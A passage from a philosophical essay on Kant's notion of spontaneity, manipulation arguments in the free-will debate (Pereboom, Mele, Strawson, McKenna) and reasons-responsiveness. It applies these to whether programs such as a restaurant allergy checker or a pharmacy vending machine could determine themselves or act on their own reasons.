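That answers Kitcher's objection, but the argument's third premise is still hard to accept. When somebody types 7 + 5 into a calculator, the laws of arithmetic determine that 12 is the right answer and the laws of electricity determine that "12" appears, and the two sets of laws don't compete. McLear could appeal to Ellis's distinction between according with a rule and acting from one, but that difference might itself lie in how the causes are organised. McLear concedes that it isn't obvious why a judgment couldn't be both naturally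 caused and based on good grounds, and that a fatalist would want a further argument. The third premise is meant to supply that argument, but anyone who thought a judgment could be both wouldn't accept the premise.

McLear also replies to Sellars, who had found a purpose of the mind's own only in practical reason. McLear points out that Kant gives theoretical reason an interest too, which is to understand things as completely as possible. Even if outside causes set the knowing mind going, that doesn't set it apart from practical reason, which also needs the senses to give it something to work on. This is convincing as a criticism of the contrast Sellars drew. If both kinds of reason need a trigger and both have a purpose, neither consideration can show that just one of them is only relatively spontaneous.

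Some of what happens in a mind fits Sellars's description. Suppose a man is chatting with a friend when an image of his keys on the kitchen table suddenly comes to him. McLear would call the image relatively spontaneous, since the man's imagination produced it in response to something. But when the man judges that he has left his keys at home, he treats the image as evidence, and he could refuse to do so. He probably would refuse if he knew that a drug he had taken was causing random images. McLear therefore thinks Kant should worry that nobody may ever really judge, and that everything we call thinking may be like the image of the keys.

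Kant could not rule this out by theoretical argument. McLear thinks Kant was entitled to believe that people are genuine reasoners, because reasoning presupposes it, but not to claim that he knew it. This makes the standard awkward to apply to machines. No mechanism in time, including a human brain, would meet it just by working as a mechanism. If people are able to think because there is more to them than experience can show, then inspecting a computer could not establish that the same isn't true of it.

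### Reasons that are not causes

McLear keeps the idea that the intellect causes its thoughts, though not in the way one event in time causes another. Kohl (2019), in *Kant on Cognizing Oneself as a Spontaneous Cognizer*, agrees that thinkers are absolutely spontaneous but denies that this spontaneity is a kind of causing. In an earlier article, which McLear quotes, Kohl points out that one proposition can entail another without causing those who accept the first to accept the second. The gardener's premises make it irrational for her to deny that the plants need water, but they don't force her to believe it. She may well accept both premises and fail to put them together.

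This view is attractive because it doesn't require a mysterious extra cause outside time. When the gardener draws her conclusion, the premises determine what she ought to conclude, and she determines herself by judging accordingly. Ellis also defends absolute spontaneity, but bases the defense on where the principle of judging comes from.

The view has trouble with people who have a good reason but judge for a bad one. Suppose the gardener knows that the soil is dry, but concludes that the plants need water only because she wants an excuse to leave a dull lunch. The dry soil supports her conclusion just as well as it does when she judges because of the soil, so support alone can't distinguish the two cases. The obvious difference is what led her to judge. If nothing causal led her to it, Kohl needs another way to tell the cases apart. McLear can say that her reason produced the judgment in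 one case and not in the other, but this requires a kind of production that nobody could ever observe.

Kohl also thinks that, for Kant, people can cognize, and perhaps even know, themselves as absolutely spontaneous thinkers. The best evidence is the passage about inner actions that Maraguat cites, where Kant says that a human being "cognizes himself also through pure apperception". Commentators usually suppose that Kant withdrew this claim in the second edition of 1787, where he added that in merely thinking, I represent myself neither as I am nor as I appear to myself. Kohl argues that Kant didn't withdraw it, and the passage about apperception appears in both editions, which supports his reading.

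McLear reads the same texts more cautiously. In Kant's strict sense, cognition of an object requires an intuition, a direct presentation of the object, which human beings get only through the senses. We can sense a headache, but we have no sensation of the act of judging. So we are conscious of ourselves as thinking without having cognition of ourselves as free. This reading fits Kant's other commitments better, although it means that he sometimes used "cognition" loosely.

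Kohl also asks why Kant seems less troubled about freedom in thinking than about freedom in acting. Part of the answer may be that acting freely requires more than thinking freely. McLear notes that a being could have a free intellect and still be unable to act on its conclusions. A smoker might reason flawlessly about the dangers of tobacco and then light a cigarette because craving alone determined what he did. His freedom in reasoning would not show that he was free to stop smoking.

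If Kohl is right that being a reason for something is not a causal relation, then a complete list of the causes inside a computer doesn't settle whether the computer has reasons. This doesn't show that a computer could be absolutely spontaneous. Kohl attributes absolute spontaneity to the self as it is in itself, which we can no more observe in ourselves than in a computer.

### Logical and transcendental freedom

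Henry Allison tried to keep what is right in the demanding readings while dropping their claims about what a thinker really is. He distinguished logical freedom from transcendental freedom, a power that no earlier cause determines. Thinkers must attribute logical freedom to themselves to regard their judgments as correct or incorrect, but it doesn't follow that they have transcendental freedom.

On Allison's view, reason is a cause only in that it gives the thinker a rule to follow, as a recipe guides a cook. McLear finds this too weak, because if the freedom of the intellect is a matter of how thinkers must conceive of themselves, it can't explain why anybody actually draws a conclusion. Allison could accept this, since he didn't offer logical freedom as an explanation of anything. But he then has to admit that we might all be wrong to think of ourselves as free. He can say only that nobody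 could think while treating the freedom to think as an illusion. A sufficiently reflective machine might also have to regard itself as free, even though it could be wrong.

| Reading | What makes thinking spontaneous | Does it rule out a mere mechanism? | Is the thinker free? | Could a machine have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | The understanding automatically gives its input a new structure | No | No | Yes |
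| Answerability | The thinker is responsible for her judgments | Usually, but on separate grounds | Yes, as far as responsibility requires | Yes, if it could answer for its judgments |
| Purpose | The understanding works towards an end of its own | Yes | No | Only if matter can have such an end |
| Freedom from natural causes | The intellect causes its thoughts by its own laws, outside time | Yes | Yes | Not simply as a mechanism, and nobody could observe anything more |
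| Non-causal self-determination | The thinker determines herself by reasons that are not causes | Yes | Yes | Not simply as a mechanism, and nobody could observe anything more |
| Logical freedom | The thinker must regard her judgments as more than effects | No | She must regard herself so | Possibly |

### Why "not merely mechanical" does not mean "free"

Brink's reading is valuable even if Kant didn't hold it, because it separates two claims that the other readings tend to conflate. One is that we can't adequately explain a system's activity by listing mechanical causes. The other is that the system is free. For example, someone who knew only the forces in a bee's muscles wouldn't know that it was building a comb, and so wouldn't understand much of what it did. But nobody concludes from this that the bee is free enough to be blamed for the comb.

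Kant would say that a complete mechanical account of the bee's body must also be possible in principle. This is compatible with the first claim if "merely mechanical" means that the mechanical account is the only true and useful one. The gardener's brain may likewise consist entirely of parts that act on one another, and it could still be true that she fetched the watering can because the soil was dry and would have left it in the shed if her finger had come out wet. Someone who knew all about the parts but had no concept of dry soil would not fully understand why she fetched the can.

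Relative spontaneity can therefore be enough for the first claim and not for the second. Suppose the gardener's way of judging plants came entirely from her grandfather, who taught her to check the soil before watering. Her spontaneity in these judgments is only relative by the definition drawn from Kant's lectures, because something outside her fixed the principle behind them. She is still reasoning, since she judges by the state of the soil and can tell her neighbour why. If freedom requires only that her judgments respond to reasons in this way, she is free, as a compatibilist may say. But if it requires that nothing outside her made her the kind of judge she is, she isn't free, however well she reasons.

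## The objection that someone else fixed the program

If the restaurant's program misses an allergy, the owner will complain to whoever wrote it. The program drew the wrong conclusion, but it followed a rule that someone else had chosen. For the same reason, many people doubt that a machine could ever determine itself, however well it reasons. In premises, the objection runs:

1. What a system does follows from its program and the data that reach it.
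2. Something outside the system fixed the program and supplied the data.
3. If outside causes fixed everything that a system's behaviour follows from, the system is not the ultimate source of that behaviour.
4. So the system is not the ultimate source of what it does.

The argument applies equally to people. If heredity and upbringing fixed how a woman thinks, her genes and her parents take the programmer's place. The conclusion also counts against self-determination or responsibility only if we add that both require being an ultimate source, which most compatibilists deny. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that this added premise merely expresses what incompatibilists already believe. They need an argument from premises a compatibilist might accept.

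A manipulation argument describes a person whom someone else has secretly altered or designed. It relies on the reader's agreement that this person isn't responsible, and concludes that ordinary people are no more responsible. In an early version from 1963, Richard Taylor imagined that a physiologist had wired him to a set of buttons, each of which gave him a desire to move in some way. When the physiologist pressed the right one, Taylor would want to squeeze a trigger, and would squeeze it. Nothing obstructed him, but he called this a perfect description of a puppet. Robert Kane used the fictional community in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two*, whose members can do whatever they want because their founder has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have.

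### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's version concerns a strong kind of responsibility, in which someone who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just for having done it, whether or not the blame would deter anyone. Caruso (2014) summarises the argument and explains how Pereboom builds into his example the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed.

Professor Plum decides, for selfish reasons, to kill a woman called White. He acts in character, because he is often selfish. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, and he wants it to be the desire that moves him. He would have decided differently if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and usually does when he has little to gain by ignoring them. Pereboom gives four accounts of how Plum came to reason as he did.

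| Case | What made Plum reason so selfishly | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists pressed a button that strengthened his selfishness | Just before he began to reason |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him | At the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His community trained him | Before he was able to prevent or change the training |
| 4 | The past and the laws of nature did so, through a normal upbringing | Over the whole history of the universe |

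Pereboom expects most readers to say that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. Case 2 moves the intervention back to the start of Plum's life, and it would be odd if he became responsible because forty years had passed instead of a few seconds. In Case 3 a community shapes Plum as the neuroscientists did, but by more familiar means, and Pereboom challenges compatibilists to say why that difference should matter. In Case 4 nobody intends to make Plum a killer. Pereboom replies that the earlier verdicts didn't depend on anyone's intentions. Plum would seem no more responsible if a machine that had formed by chance had produced the same states in his brain. In all four cases, factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision, and Pereboom thinks this best explains why he isn't responsible in any of them.

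Pereboom claims that no step in his argument makes a difference relevant to responsibility. This is stronger than claiming that each step is small. An argument that moves by small steps can mislead, because small differences add up. Neighbouring shades on a paint chart may look the same, although the first is red and the last is orange. A compatibilist who rejects Pereboom's claim should be able to point to the step that makes a relevant difference.

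The argument depends most on the case with the button, because the verdict there is carried over to the other cases. Critics objected that a man under such control is no longer an agent. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* therefore compares the button to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without stopping them from being agents. In the example, the neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of selfishness will just ensure Plum's decision to kill White, and they induce exactly 15. If a good journal had accepted one of Plum's papers that day, the decision would have required 16, and White would have lived. So Plum's reasoning still responds to his circumstances. Another critic, Eddy Nahmias, suspected that readers excuse Plum because they imagine the neuroscientists increasing the dose whenever he wavers. Pereboom stipulates that their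 equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

### Mele's designed zygote

Scientists interfered with Plum, which might seem to make him a special case. Alfred Mele described an agent with whom nobody interferes after conception. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) gives the story in full. A goddess called Diana knows the laws and exact present state of the deterministic universe she lives in. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a zygote with a particular make-up, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about, and she creates that zygote. The man, Ernie, grows up like anyone else. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over and does what Diana foresaw.

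Mele doesn't say what Ernie does, but we may suppose that he burns down a neighbour's barn. The argument is then short:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for burning down the barn.
2. Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So an ordinary person in a deterministic universe does not act freely and is not responsible either.

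The story gives few grounds for distinguishing Ernie from everyone else. Diana never overrides his decisions or changes values he already holds. He has the same childhood he would have had if an identical zygote had formed naturally. Mele adds that we may suppose Diana is raving mad and so not responsible herself, in which case we can't excuse Ernie by saying that all the blame has passed to her.

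Only her plan remains, and Fischer (2011), in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, asks whether it would matter if Ernie had come about in the usual way, from two parents who had very specific intentions about what he would do at thirty. He thinks it plainly would not. A couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and their son may still be fully responsible for how he runs it. Fischer therefore accepts Mele's second premise but uses it to reject the first, arguing that if an ordinary determined man would be responsible for the fire, so is Ernie.

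Stephen Kearns objected to arguments of this kind with a dilemma. If Diana's design takes away Ernie's responsibility, he differs in a relevant way from ordinary people, who have no designer. If it doesn't, the argument should work without her, but then it has to rely on examples of people whose actions are determined and whom nobody designed, and those examples don't produce the same reaction. Pereboom's example of a machine without a designer is meant to answer the second part of the dilemma, but a machine that assembles itself by chance and then reprograms a man is not an ordinary cause.

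### Whether a designed agent could be responsible

McKenna advises compatibilists not to spend much effort looking for a difference between manipulated and ordinary people, because an opponent can revise the story to remove any difference they find, as Pereboom did with his 15 units. Instead, McKenna goes through the four cases backwards to question the verdict that Plum isn't responsible.

McKenna begins with the Plum of Case 4, who had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. This Plum can feel remorse at having killed White, or a horrible pride in it. He resents insults and is grateful for favours. A reader who hasn't taken a side should treat his responsibility as an open question, since the argument is supposed to settle it. By Pereboom's own account, no step between the cases makes a relevant difference, so the question should still be open in the case with the button. McKenna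 claims to have shown only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there.

Pereboom answers that new evidence can settle an open question, so someone who is undecided about Case 4 should let the clearer reaction to Case 1 decide it. McKenna grants that this reaction is some evidence, but thinks that other cases support the opposite conclusion. His example is Ann, who as a small child watched a parent die slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that nobody should waste life, and she has lived accordingly. She had no more control over this than Plum had over his training, yet she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for what she does as a result. Pereboom accepts that this common reaction counts against his view.

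McKenna also thinks that judgments about Ann deserve more trust. People learned to apply the concept of responsibility among people with parents and illnesses, and have no practice applying it to killers whom neuroscientists control by radio. This is a good reason to be cautious about Case 1, but less of a reason to be cautious about Ernie, whose life is ordinary apart from its first moment. However, McKenna finds that people are also much less inclined to excuse Ernie, and he thinks compatibilists can say outright that Ernie is responsible.

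Part of the discomfort about Ernie may concern who gets to blame him. It would be outrageous for Diana to scold him for the fire. Patrick Todd, who tells a similar story about God, argues that the designer has no right to blame such a man because the man isn't blameworthy. But then anyone else's blame would be just as inappropriate, and as Matt King noticed, the designer's blame seems objectionable in a special way. Blame from the neighbour who lost the barn doesn't seem objectionable in that way, because the neighbour had no part in planning the fire.

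Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who reacts differently to the cases need not be irrational. If so, having had a designer does not settle whether a system can determine itself. What the designer made matters a great deal. McKenna insists that his reply works only if the manipulated person has the psychological depth of an ordinary human being, which Taylor's puppet lacks. The restaurant's program lacks it too, and would lack it even if its code had been produced by chance, by a lightning strike.

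### Bypassing and education

Another of Mele's examples suggests that history matters all the same. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of them, and succeeded. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, finds on reflection that the desire fits everything she cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Many people would blame Chuck for his murders but not Sally for hers, although the two now think in much the same way.

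Harry Frankfurt would treat Sally and Chuck alike. In his view, how freely people act depends on how their wants fit together when they act, not on where those wants came from. McKenna once proposed a compromise in which Sally and Chuck are equally responsible for the killing, but Chuck is also responsible for having become a killer.

Defenders of the historical reply think Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists bypassed her. De Marco describes their view as saying that a person may lack responsibility if she acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. The night before, Sally could have considered an argument for murdering George and rejected it, but the psychologists gave her no chance to do so. A teacher who wants to change a student's mind, by contrast, has to contend with the student's existing beliefs. If a girl hears in class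 that her grandfather's generation was wrong about something, she can ask for evidence, take the question home, and decide the teacher is mistaken.

The fact that the psychologists bypassed Sally is a better explanation for excusing her than their intentions are. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a woman as sweet as Sally, who undergoes the same change overnight because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Nobody intended the change, but the storm bypassed Natalie too, and most people who excuse Sally would want to excuse Natalie.

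The historical reply has more trouble with how an agent's values begin. A newborn has no values with which to resist its first lessons, so, unlike later lessons, they have no judgment to get past. In Case 3, Plum's community finished training him before he could object, and Diana finished her work on Ernie before he had a brain. As De Marco and Cyr point out, a view about bypassing can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person, because nobody bypassed capacities that he had already developed.

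That may be the right result for a defender of compatibilism. Fischer thinks that Plum may well be responsible in Case 2, where the design comes at the start of his life, but not in Case 1, where the neuroscientists intervene when he is an adult. Pereboom disagrees, because a person who behaves badly after hearing that the home team lost still acts from his own powers of reasoning, and the button did no more to Plum than the bad news does to that person. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, defends a sharper division. He argues that the neuroscientists change the kind of process that leads to the killing, so that Plum no longer exercises his own agency at all, whereas ordinary determinism leaves that agency intact.

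According to the historical reply, writing a machine's first program differs from tampering with a program it already has. A programmer who installs the first rules in an empty machine doesn't bypass its ability to examine and revise rules, because it has no such ability yet. Overwriting the rules of a machine that already has this ability is closer to what the psychologists did to Sally. The original programmer, the target of the objection, is therefore the less serious threat to self-determination. But the historical reply doesn't show that a system whose first principles came from outside can determine itself.

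### Nobody chooses their first principles

McKenna recalls Frankfurt's remark that conditions beyond our control inevitably shape and sustain us. To escape this, a person would have to create herself, and McKenna doubts that the idea is coherent. If it is coherent but impossible for creatures like us, he asks why something less would not be good enough.

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, starts from the same fact and concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything. (This is Galen Strawson, a British philosopher.) Somewhat shortened, his argument is:

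1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way.
4. She can make such a choice only by principles she already has, such as preferences and ideals.
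5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must also have chosen those principles, by means of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Strawson accepts that people change themselves. A man with a bad temper may decide to become patient and work at it for years. But he decides to because he already wants to be a better father than his own was, and he keeps it up because he is already fairly stubborn. If earlier efforts made him stubborn, something explains those efforts too. His first attempt to improve himself came from a character he had no part in making.

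Even if the man had a self that stood apart from his character, considered the inclinations it gives him, and then decided, that self would still decide as it does because of the way it is, and it wouldn't have made itself. Strawson counts Kant among those who believed that people make their own characters, but Kant's timeless self faces the same regress.

Compatibilists can accept everything Strawson says about self-creation but still reject the second step. They say a woman can be responsible for returning a lost wallet without being responsible for having become honest. Strawson replies that they have changed the subject. By true responsibility he means the kind that would make it at least intelligible for someone to justly suffer in hell forever, and he thinks most people believe they have it.

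He may be right about what people believe. But if self-determination also requires self-creation, then a saint, a chess program and a wind-up watch all fail for the same reason, and the standard can't distinguish them. Mickelson reaches a similar diagnosis of Ernie. She thinks his problem is that he didn't create himself in the way that freedom requires, not that deterministic laws govern him, and she concludes that free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. On this diagnosis, Diana only draws attention to a condition Ernie shares with everybody. The original objection was that a program can't determine itself because somebody else fixed it. If the regress is what makes this true, the objection no longer gives us a reason to think that programs are worse off than people.

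### Why randomness does not help

Strawson thinks a random event can't end the regress, even though nothing outside the system or in its past would settle how the event turned out. He finds it absurd that an event for which a person isn't responsible could make her responsible for who she is. If a random event in the bad-tempered man's brain made him patient, his patience would be a matter of luck, and he wouldn't be responsible for it.

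Briegel (2018), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, makes the same point about machines. He suggests that people don't credit an artificial agent with free will because a program determines its next step. If the programmer adds random steps, the agent goes from being the slave of a deterministic program to being "the slave of a random program", a phrase Briegel credits to the physicist Sandu Popescu. Such an agent is harder to predict but has no more control over what it does, like a lottery machine that runs on radioactive decay.

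Manipulation stories also confirm this. De Marco and Cyr imagine Paru, a sweet-natured woman whom manipulators change as they changed Sally, but in a universe that is not deterministic. Until the last moment, she could kill either of her twin neighbours or pass out, and she kills one of them. Most people who excuse Sally will excuse Paru too, and the indeterminism does not make the killing any more her own.

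Briegel nevertheless finds a use for randomness. He describes an agent whose memory is a network of short clips of past experience. When the agent perceives something, one clip becomes active and then activates another with a certain probability, so a random path runs through the memory. The agent can also combine and vary clips into episodes that never happened. When the path reaches a clip with the right features, the agent acts, then evaluates the result and adjusts the probabilities for next time. It therefore plays through possible futures before it acts, and Briegel says that its past no longer enslaves it.

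This is a sensible account of creativity, but the randomness only supplies candidates. The rules for varying clips determine which episodes the agent can imagine, and the rules of evaluation determine which of them it will repeat. Briegel compares the rules of variation to what Kant called *a priori* conditions, which come before any experience. He also says that the agent needs room for variation around past experience, rather than randomness itself. If that is right, a fixed formula that produced equally varied candidates would serve the agent as well as quantum randomness, and whether the agent determines itself depends on how it selects among them.

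### Whether learning changes the answer

Briegel's agent learns, and so does nearly every creature that people are tempted to call free. The restaurant's program did not learn, because its rule about allergens never changed. Suppose the owner replaces it with a program that adds a rule whenever an allergic guest falls ill after eating a dish it had passed as safe. The new rule marks the dish as unsafe for anyone with that allergy. One week two guests who can't eat shellfish fall ill after eating chips, and the program starts to warn such guests against the chips. Neither the programmer nor the owner knew that the kitchen was frying them in the same oil as the prawns.

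If $P_n$ is the program's set of rules at some stage and $x_n$ is what happens next in the restaurant, the new set of rules is

$$P_{n+1} = M(P_n, x_n)$$

where $M$ is the meta-rule, the rule for changing rules. The programmer wrote $M$, and $M$ never changes. We could therefore describe the same machine as a fixed program after all, by treating its current rules as part of its state and $M$ as its inner principle. By the definition taken from Kant's watch, the machine has only relative spontaneity, as before. Letting it rewrite $M$ would not change this, because the first rewriting would have to follow some rule that the machine hadn't written. This is Strawson's regress again, except that in a machine it's easy to see where it stops.

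Learning reduces how much of the explanation leads back to the programmer. The old program warned Anna about peanuts because of what the programmer wrote about ingredients and allergies, but to understand why the new one warns people about chips, one has to know about the oil. The same meta-rule in the restaurant next door would produce different rules. This doesn't mean that the machine has gained whatever the programmer has lost, since the oil is outside the machine too. Learning is also only as good as the meta-rule. A program that dropped every warning the guests complained about would be learning too, and it would soon hardly warn anyone.

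A person who revises the values she grew up with seems to do more than this. A man whose parents taught him to be thrifty might keep his house cold all winter. When his daughter's asthma gets worse, he decides that he has cared too much about money. He judges thrift by the standard of kindness, which his parents also taught him. Some years later he may revise his idea of kindness too, if he notices that he gives in to his daughter too easily and decides that being kind to her sometimes means refusing her. The restaurant's program, by contrast, has no way to evaluate its meta-rule. It can't check whether a guest who fell ill had simply caught a cold, or whether keeping guests healthy is worth the trouble.

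Strawson would answer that the man must still have some ways of weighing one value against another that he has never examined, and that these come from his genes and his childhood. That is probably true. If so, the man has a meta-rule too, and he differs from the program in how much of himself he can review. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, and none of the arguments about designers shows that a machine could not review as much of itself as the man can.

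### What a self-acquired principle could be

Ellis contrasted a given inner principle with a self-acquired one. If acquiring a principle oneself means creating it from nothing, the regress shows that nobody has ever done it. If it means choosing the principle deliberately, then Chuck's wholehearted cruelty is self-acquired, while Sally's original kindness may not be, if she was born gentle. This second meaning is partly right, since Chuck did make himself what he is, but it excludes most of what people regard as their own, because hardly anyone chooses to believe in honesty or arithmetic.

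A more useful definition counts a principle as self-acquired if the system holds it because it has tested the principle against other things it accepts, and would give it up if it failed. It doesn't matter whether the principle first came from a parent, a programmer or a lucky accident. This fits Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), which argues that responsibility calls for a positive historical condition, meaning that something of the right kind must have happened in the agent's past. It isn't enough that nothing of the wrong kind happened.

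Sally's case shows that the definition needs one more clause. When she wakes up wanting to kill George, she does test the desire and it passes, but it could not have failed, because the psychologists replaced the values she would have tested it against. So the standards that a system uses to check a principle must not all have arrived with the principle. Education usually meets this condition, because a student learns one thing at a time and can check each new lesson against older ones. An upbringing that cuts a child off from every other source of ideas may not meet it.

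Ernie meets the definition as well as anyone does. Diana foresaw every test he would make, but he still made them, and he would have given up a principle that failed. Incompatibilists will say that this is not enough for him to deserve blame, and the definition does not refute them. But it does explain how something that comes from outside can become a person's own. The restaurant's learning program has only the beginnings of such a principle. It added the rule about chips because of what happened to two guests, but nobody gave it a way to take a rule back, so it would keep warning people about the chips even if the kitchen changed its oil.

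## What it takes to act on one's own reasons

A man may have thought carefully about drunk driving and decided that nobody should do it, yet walk home from the pub only because he has lost his car keys. He does what his principle requires, but not because of it. Testing a principle and being ready to give it up may make it his own, but to act on it he also has to be motivated by it.

### Three ways to refuse a request

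Suppose a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a pharmacy's vending machine for ibuprofen. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding, which is a good reason to refuse. The machine keeps its drawer shut, which could have several explanations.

Perhaps the drawer has jammed. The refusal then fits the reason, since a good pharmacist would have refused too, but the machine would have refused anyone.

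Or perhaps the machine finds warfarin in the customer's record, then finds warfarin and ibuprofen on a list of dangerous pairs. Now a state that represents the reason causes the refusal. If the record hadn't mentioned warfarin, the customer would have got his ibuprofen.

However, it isn't enough for a state that represents the reason to cause the refusal. Suppose the record has room for only seven letters, so the word "warfarin" crashes the program, and a crash locks every drawer. That state would still cause the refusal, but the danger of bleeding would have nothing to do with it. The machine would also refuse to sell this customer toothpaste, and it would sell ibuprofen to someone on aspirin, which is also a dangerous combination, because "aspirin" fits in the record.

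The pharmacist behind the counter refuses because she takes the danger to count against selling. Her other actions show this, since she also suggests paracetamol and warns him about aspirin. If he shows her a letter saying that he stopped taking warfarin a month ago, she changes her mind. She could also recognise the danger and decide that something else mattered more. The machine with the list does a little of this, because its warfarin entry affects every relevant sale. But it can't weigh the danger against anything or consider whether the record is out of date.

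### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made this sort of flexibility a condition of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds moderately well to reasons. A mechanism, in their sense, is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test how well it responds to reasons, we keep the process the same, change the reasons, and ask what she would do.

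The test requires the process to be both receptive and reactive. A receptive process recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern. A pharmacist who saw a one-in-a-hundred risk of bleeding as a reason to refuse, but not a one-in-ten risk, would not understand why the risk matters. A reactive process turns recognised reasons into action. Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity than receptivity, because people often see what they should do and fail to do it. A pharmacist in a hurry may sell the ibuprofen although she knows she should refuse. She is still responsible if the same process would have led her to refuse for some good reason, such as an inspector in the shop.

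Alfred Mele objected that this requirement is too easy to satisfy. He imagined a man so afraid of open spaces that he won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house caught fire. The man reacts to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. It is hard to say how reactive to reasons a person must be to be responsible, and any answer will probably be a matter of degree.

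The mechanism must also be the agent's own, because someone could implant a perfectly responsive one overnight. Fischer and Ravizza think people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them. As they grow up, they come to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. The pharmacy's machine has nothing like this view of itself.

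### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt thought that whether a motive is a person's own depends on how the person relates to it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compared two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him. The other is glad of his craving and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thought that a force other than his own moves the unwilling addict, while the willing addict has made his desire his own. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for someone who has no view about which of his desires should move him.

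Suppose the pharmacist refuses the customer because his accent irritates her, then notices this and is ashamed. She acted on her irritation but didn't want it to be her reason. On Frankfurt's view, the refusal is less fully hers than if she had refused because of the warfarin, a reason she approves of.

Gary Watson asked why a person's approval of her own desire should have any special authority. If wanting to be moved by a desire is just another desire, she might disapprove of that one too, and would then need a further desire to settle the matter. Frankfurt later answered that a person can be wholehearted, meaning that she has no remaining conflict about what she wants and no reason to look for one. This stops the regress, but a fanatic can also be wholehearted, and so can someone whose values were all implanted by someone else.

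An engineer could give the pharmacy's machine a second program that checks what led to each refusal and cancels any that depended on the customer's postcode. The objection that this is only one program controlling another is Watson's again, and people face it too. If anything could make the checking program the machine's own point of view, it would be the program's connection with the rest of what the machine does.

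### Choosing from inclination and choosing from principle

Sellars thought that having a point of view on one's motives was still not enough if inclination always determined what one did. O'Shea explains that Sellars regarded willing as a kind of thinking. Willing is a commitment to do something here and now, a thought that affects the world through the pharmacist's limbs, whereas seeing the customer at the counter is a thought that the world produces through her senses.

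Sellars begins the last quarter of his 1970 address with an agent whose practical reason only serves its desires. It combines what it wants with what it knows, works out the possible courses of action, and takes the one that appetite has "ratified". The pharmacist might reason this way that selling would earn her a few pounds but refusing would protect her licence, and refuse because she cares more about the licence. Her reasoning may be excellent, but its aim, her own happiness, comes from nature. Sellars says much the same of someone who refuses out of sympathy, since that choice also depends on what she happens to feel.

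He then asked what it would be for practical reason to have an aim of its own. His answer was a general intention that any of us should do whatever promotes our common good. He didn't try to prove that this was exactly Kant's moral law. From it the pharmacist can reason as follows:

1. Let any of us do what promotes our common good.
2. Here, refusing to sell the ibuprofen promotes our common good.
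3. So let me now refuse.

A cynic can follow every step of this inference and still sell the ibuprofen. To act on the principle, she has to affirm the opening premise. She may also be drawn to a rival premise, that she should promote her own happiness, which implies that she should make the sale. She acts from principle if she refuses because the principle implies that she should, even though refusing will cost her money. She acts from inclination if she sells because it will benefit her, even though she sees that selling goes against the principle.

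Sellars thought that which premise the agent affirms is up to her, and that having practical reason doesn't guarantee that she will affirm the principle. O'Shea suggests this was meant to help with an old difficulty for Kant. If acting freely meant following the moral law, nobody could freely do wrong.

A follower of David Hume would reply that caring about the common good is one more desire. Even so, the pharmacist who refuses out of sympathy might sell to a customer she can't stand, while the one who refuses on principle would not. The second pharmacist's reason is more general, but it doesn't free her from outside causes, since her upbringing may explain why she affirms the principle.

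The account also appears circular. According to O'Shea, Sellars explained what people ought to do by the intentions they share, but he explained intentions by their role in a practice that already contains norms. O'Shea thinks the circle is harmless, because people inherit a practice with its norms in place and revise it piece by piece. If so, a machine could not acquire a principle merely by storing the sentence that expresses it, but would have to take part in the practice. Because the principle is about "us", it would also matter whether the machine was one of the people the principle covers.

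### Ned Block's table and the puppet

Two imaginary machines show how much these conditions depend on what happens inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up every reply. Its builders write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that opens with all three lines, and so on. Nobody could build such a machine. If people could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, thirty turns would allow

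$$1000^{30} = 10^{90}$$

different conversations, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because he wanted to show that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. He thought that all the intelligence on display belonged to the people who wrote the table.

Suppose a table of this kind runs the machine in the pharmacy. It refuses ibuprofen to customers who mention warfarin, allows the sale if they mention a doctor's letter, and explains the danger to anyone who complains. From outside it looks as responsive as the pharmacist. But if an engineer deleted ibuprofen and warfarin from the ordinary machine's list of dangerous pairs, she would change how it treats every customer on warfarin, while editing a line of Block's table would change only one reply in one conversation. No part of the table guides its replies across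 conversations, as a belief about warfarin would.

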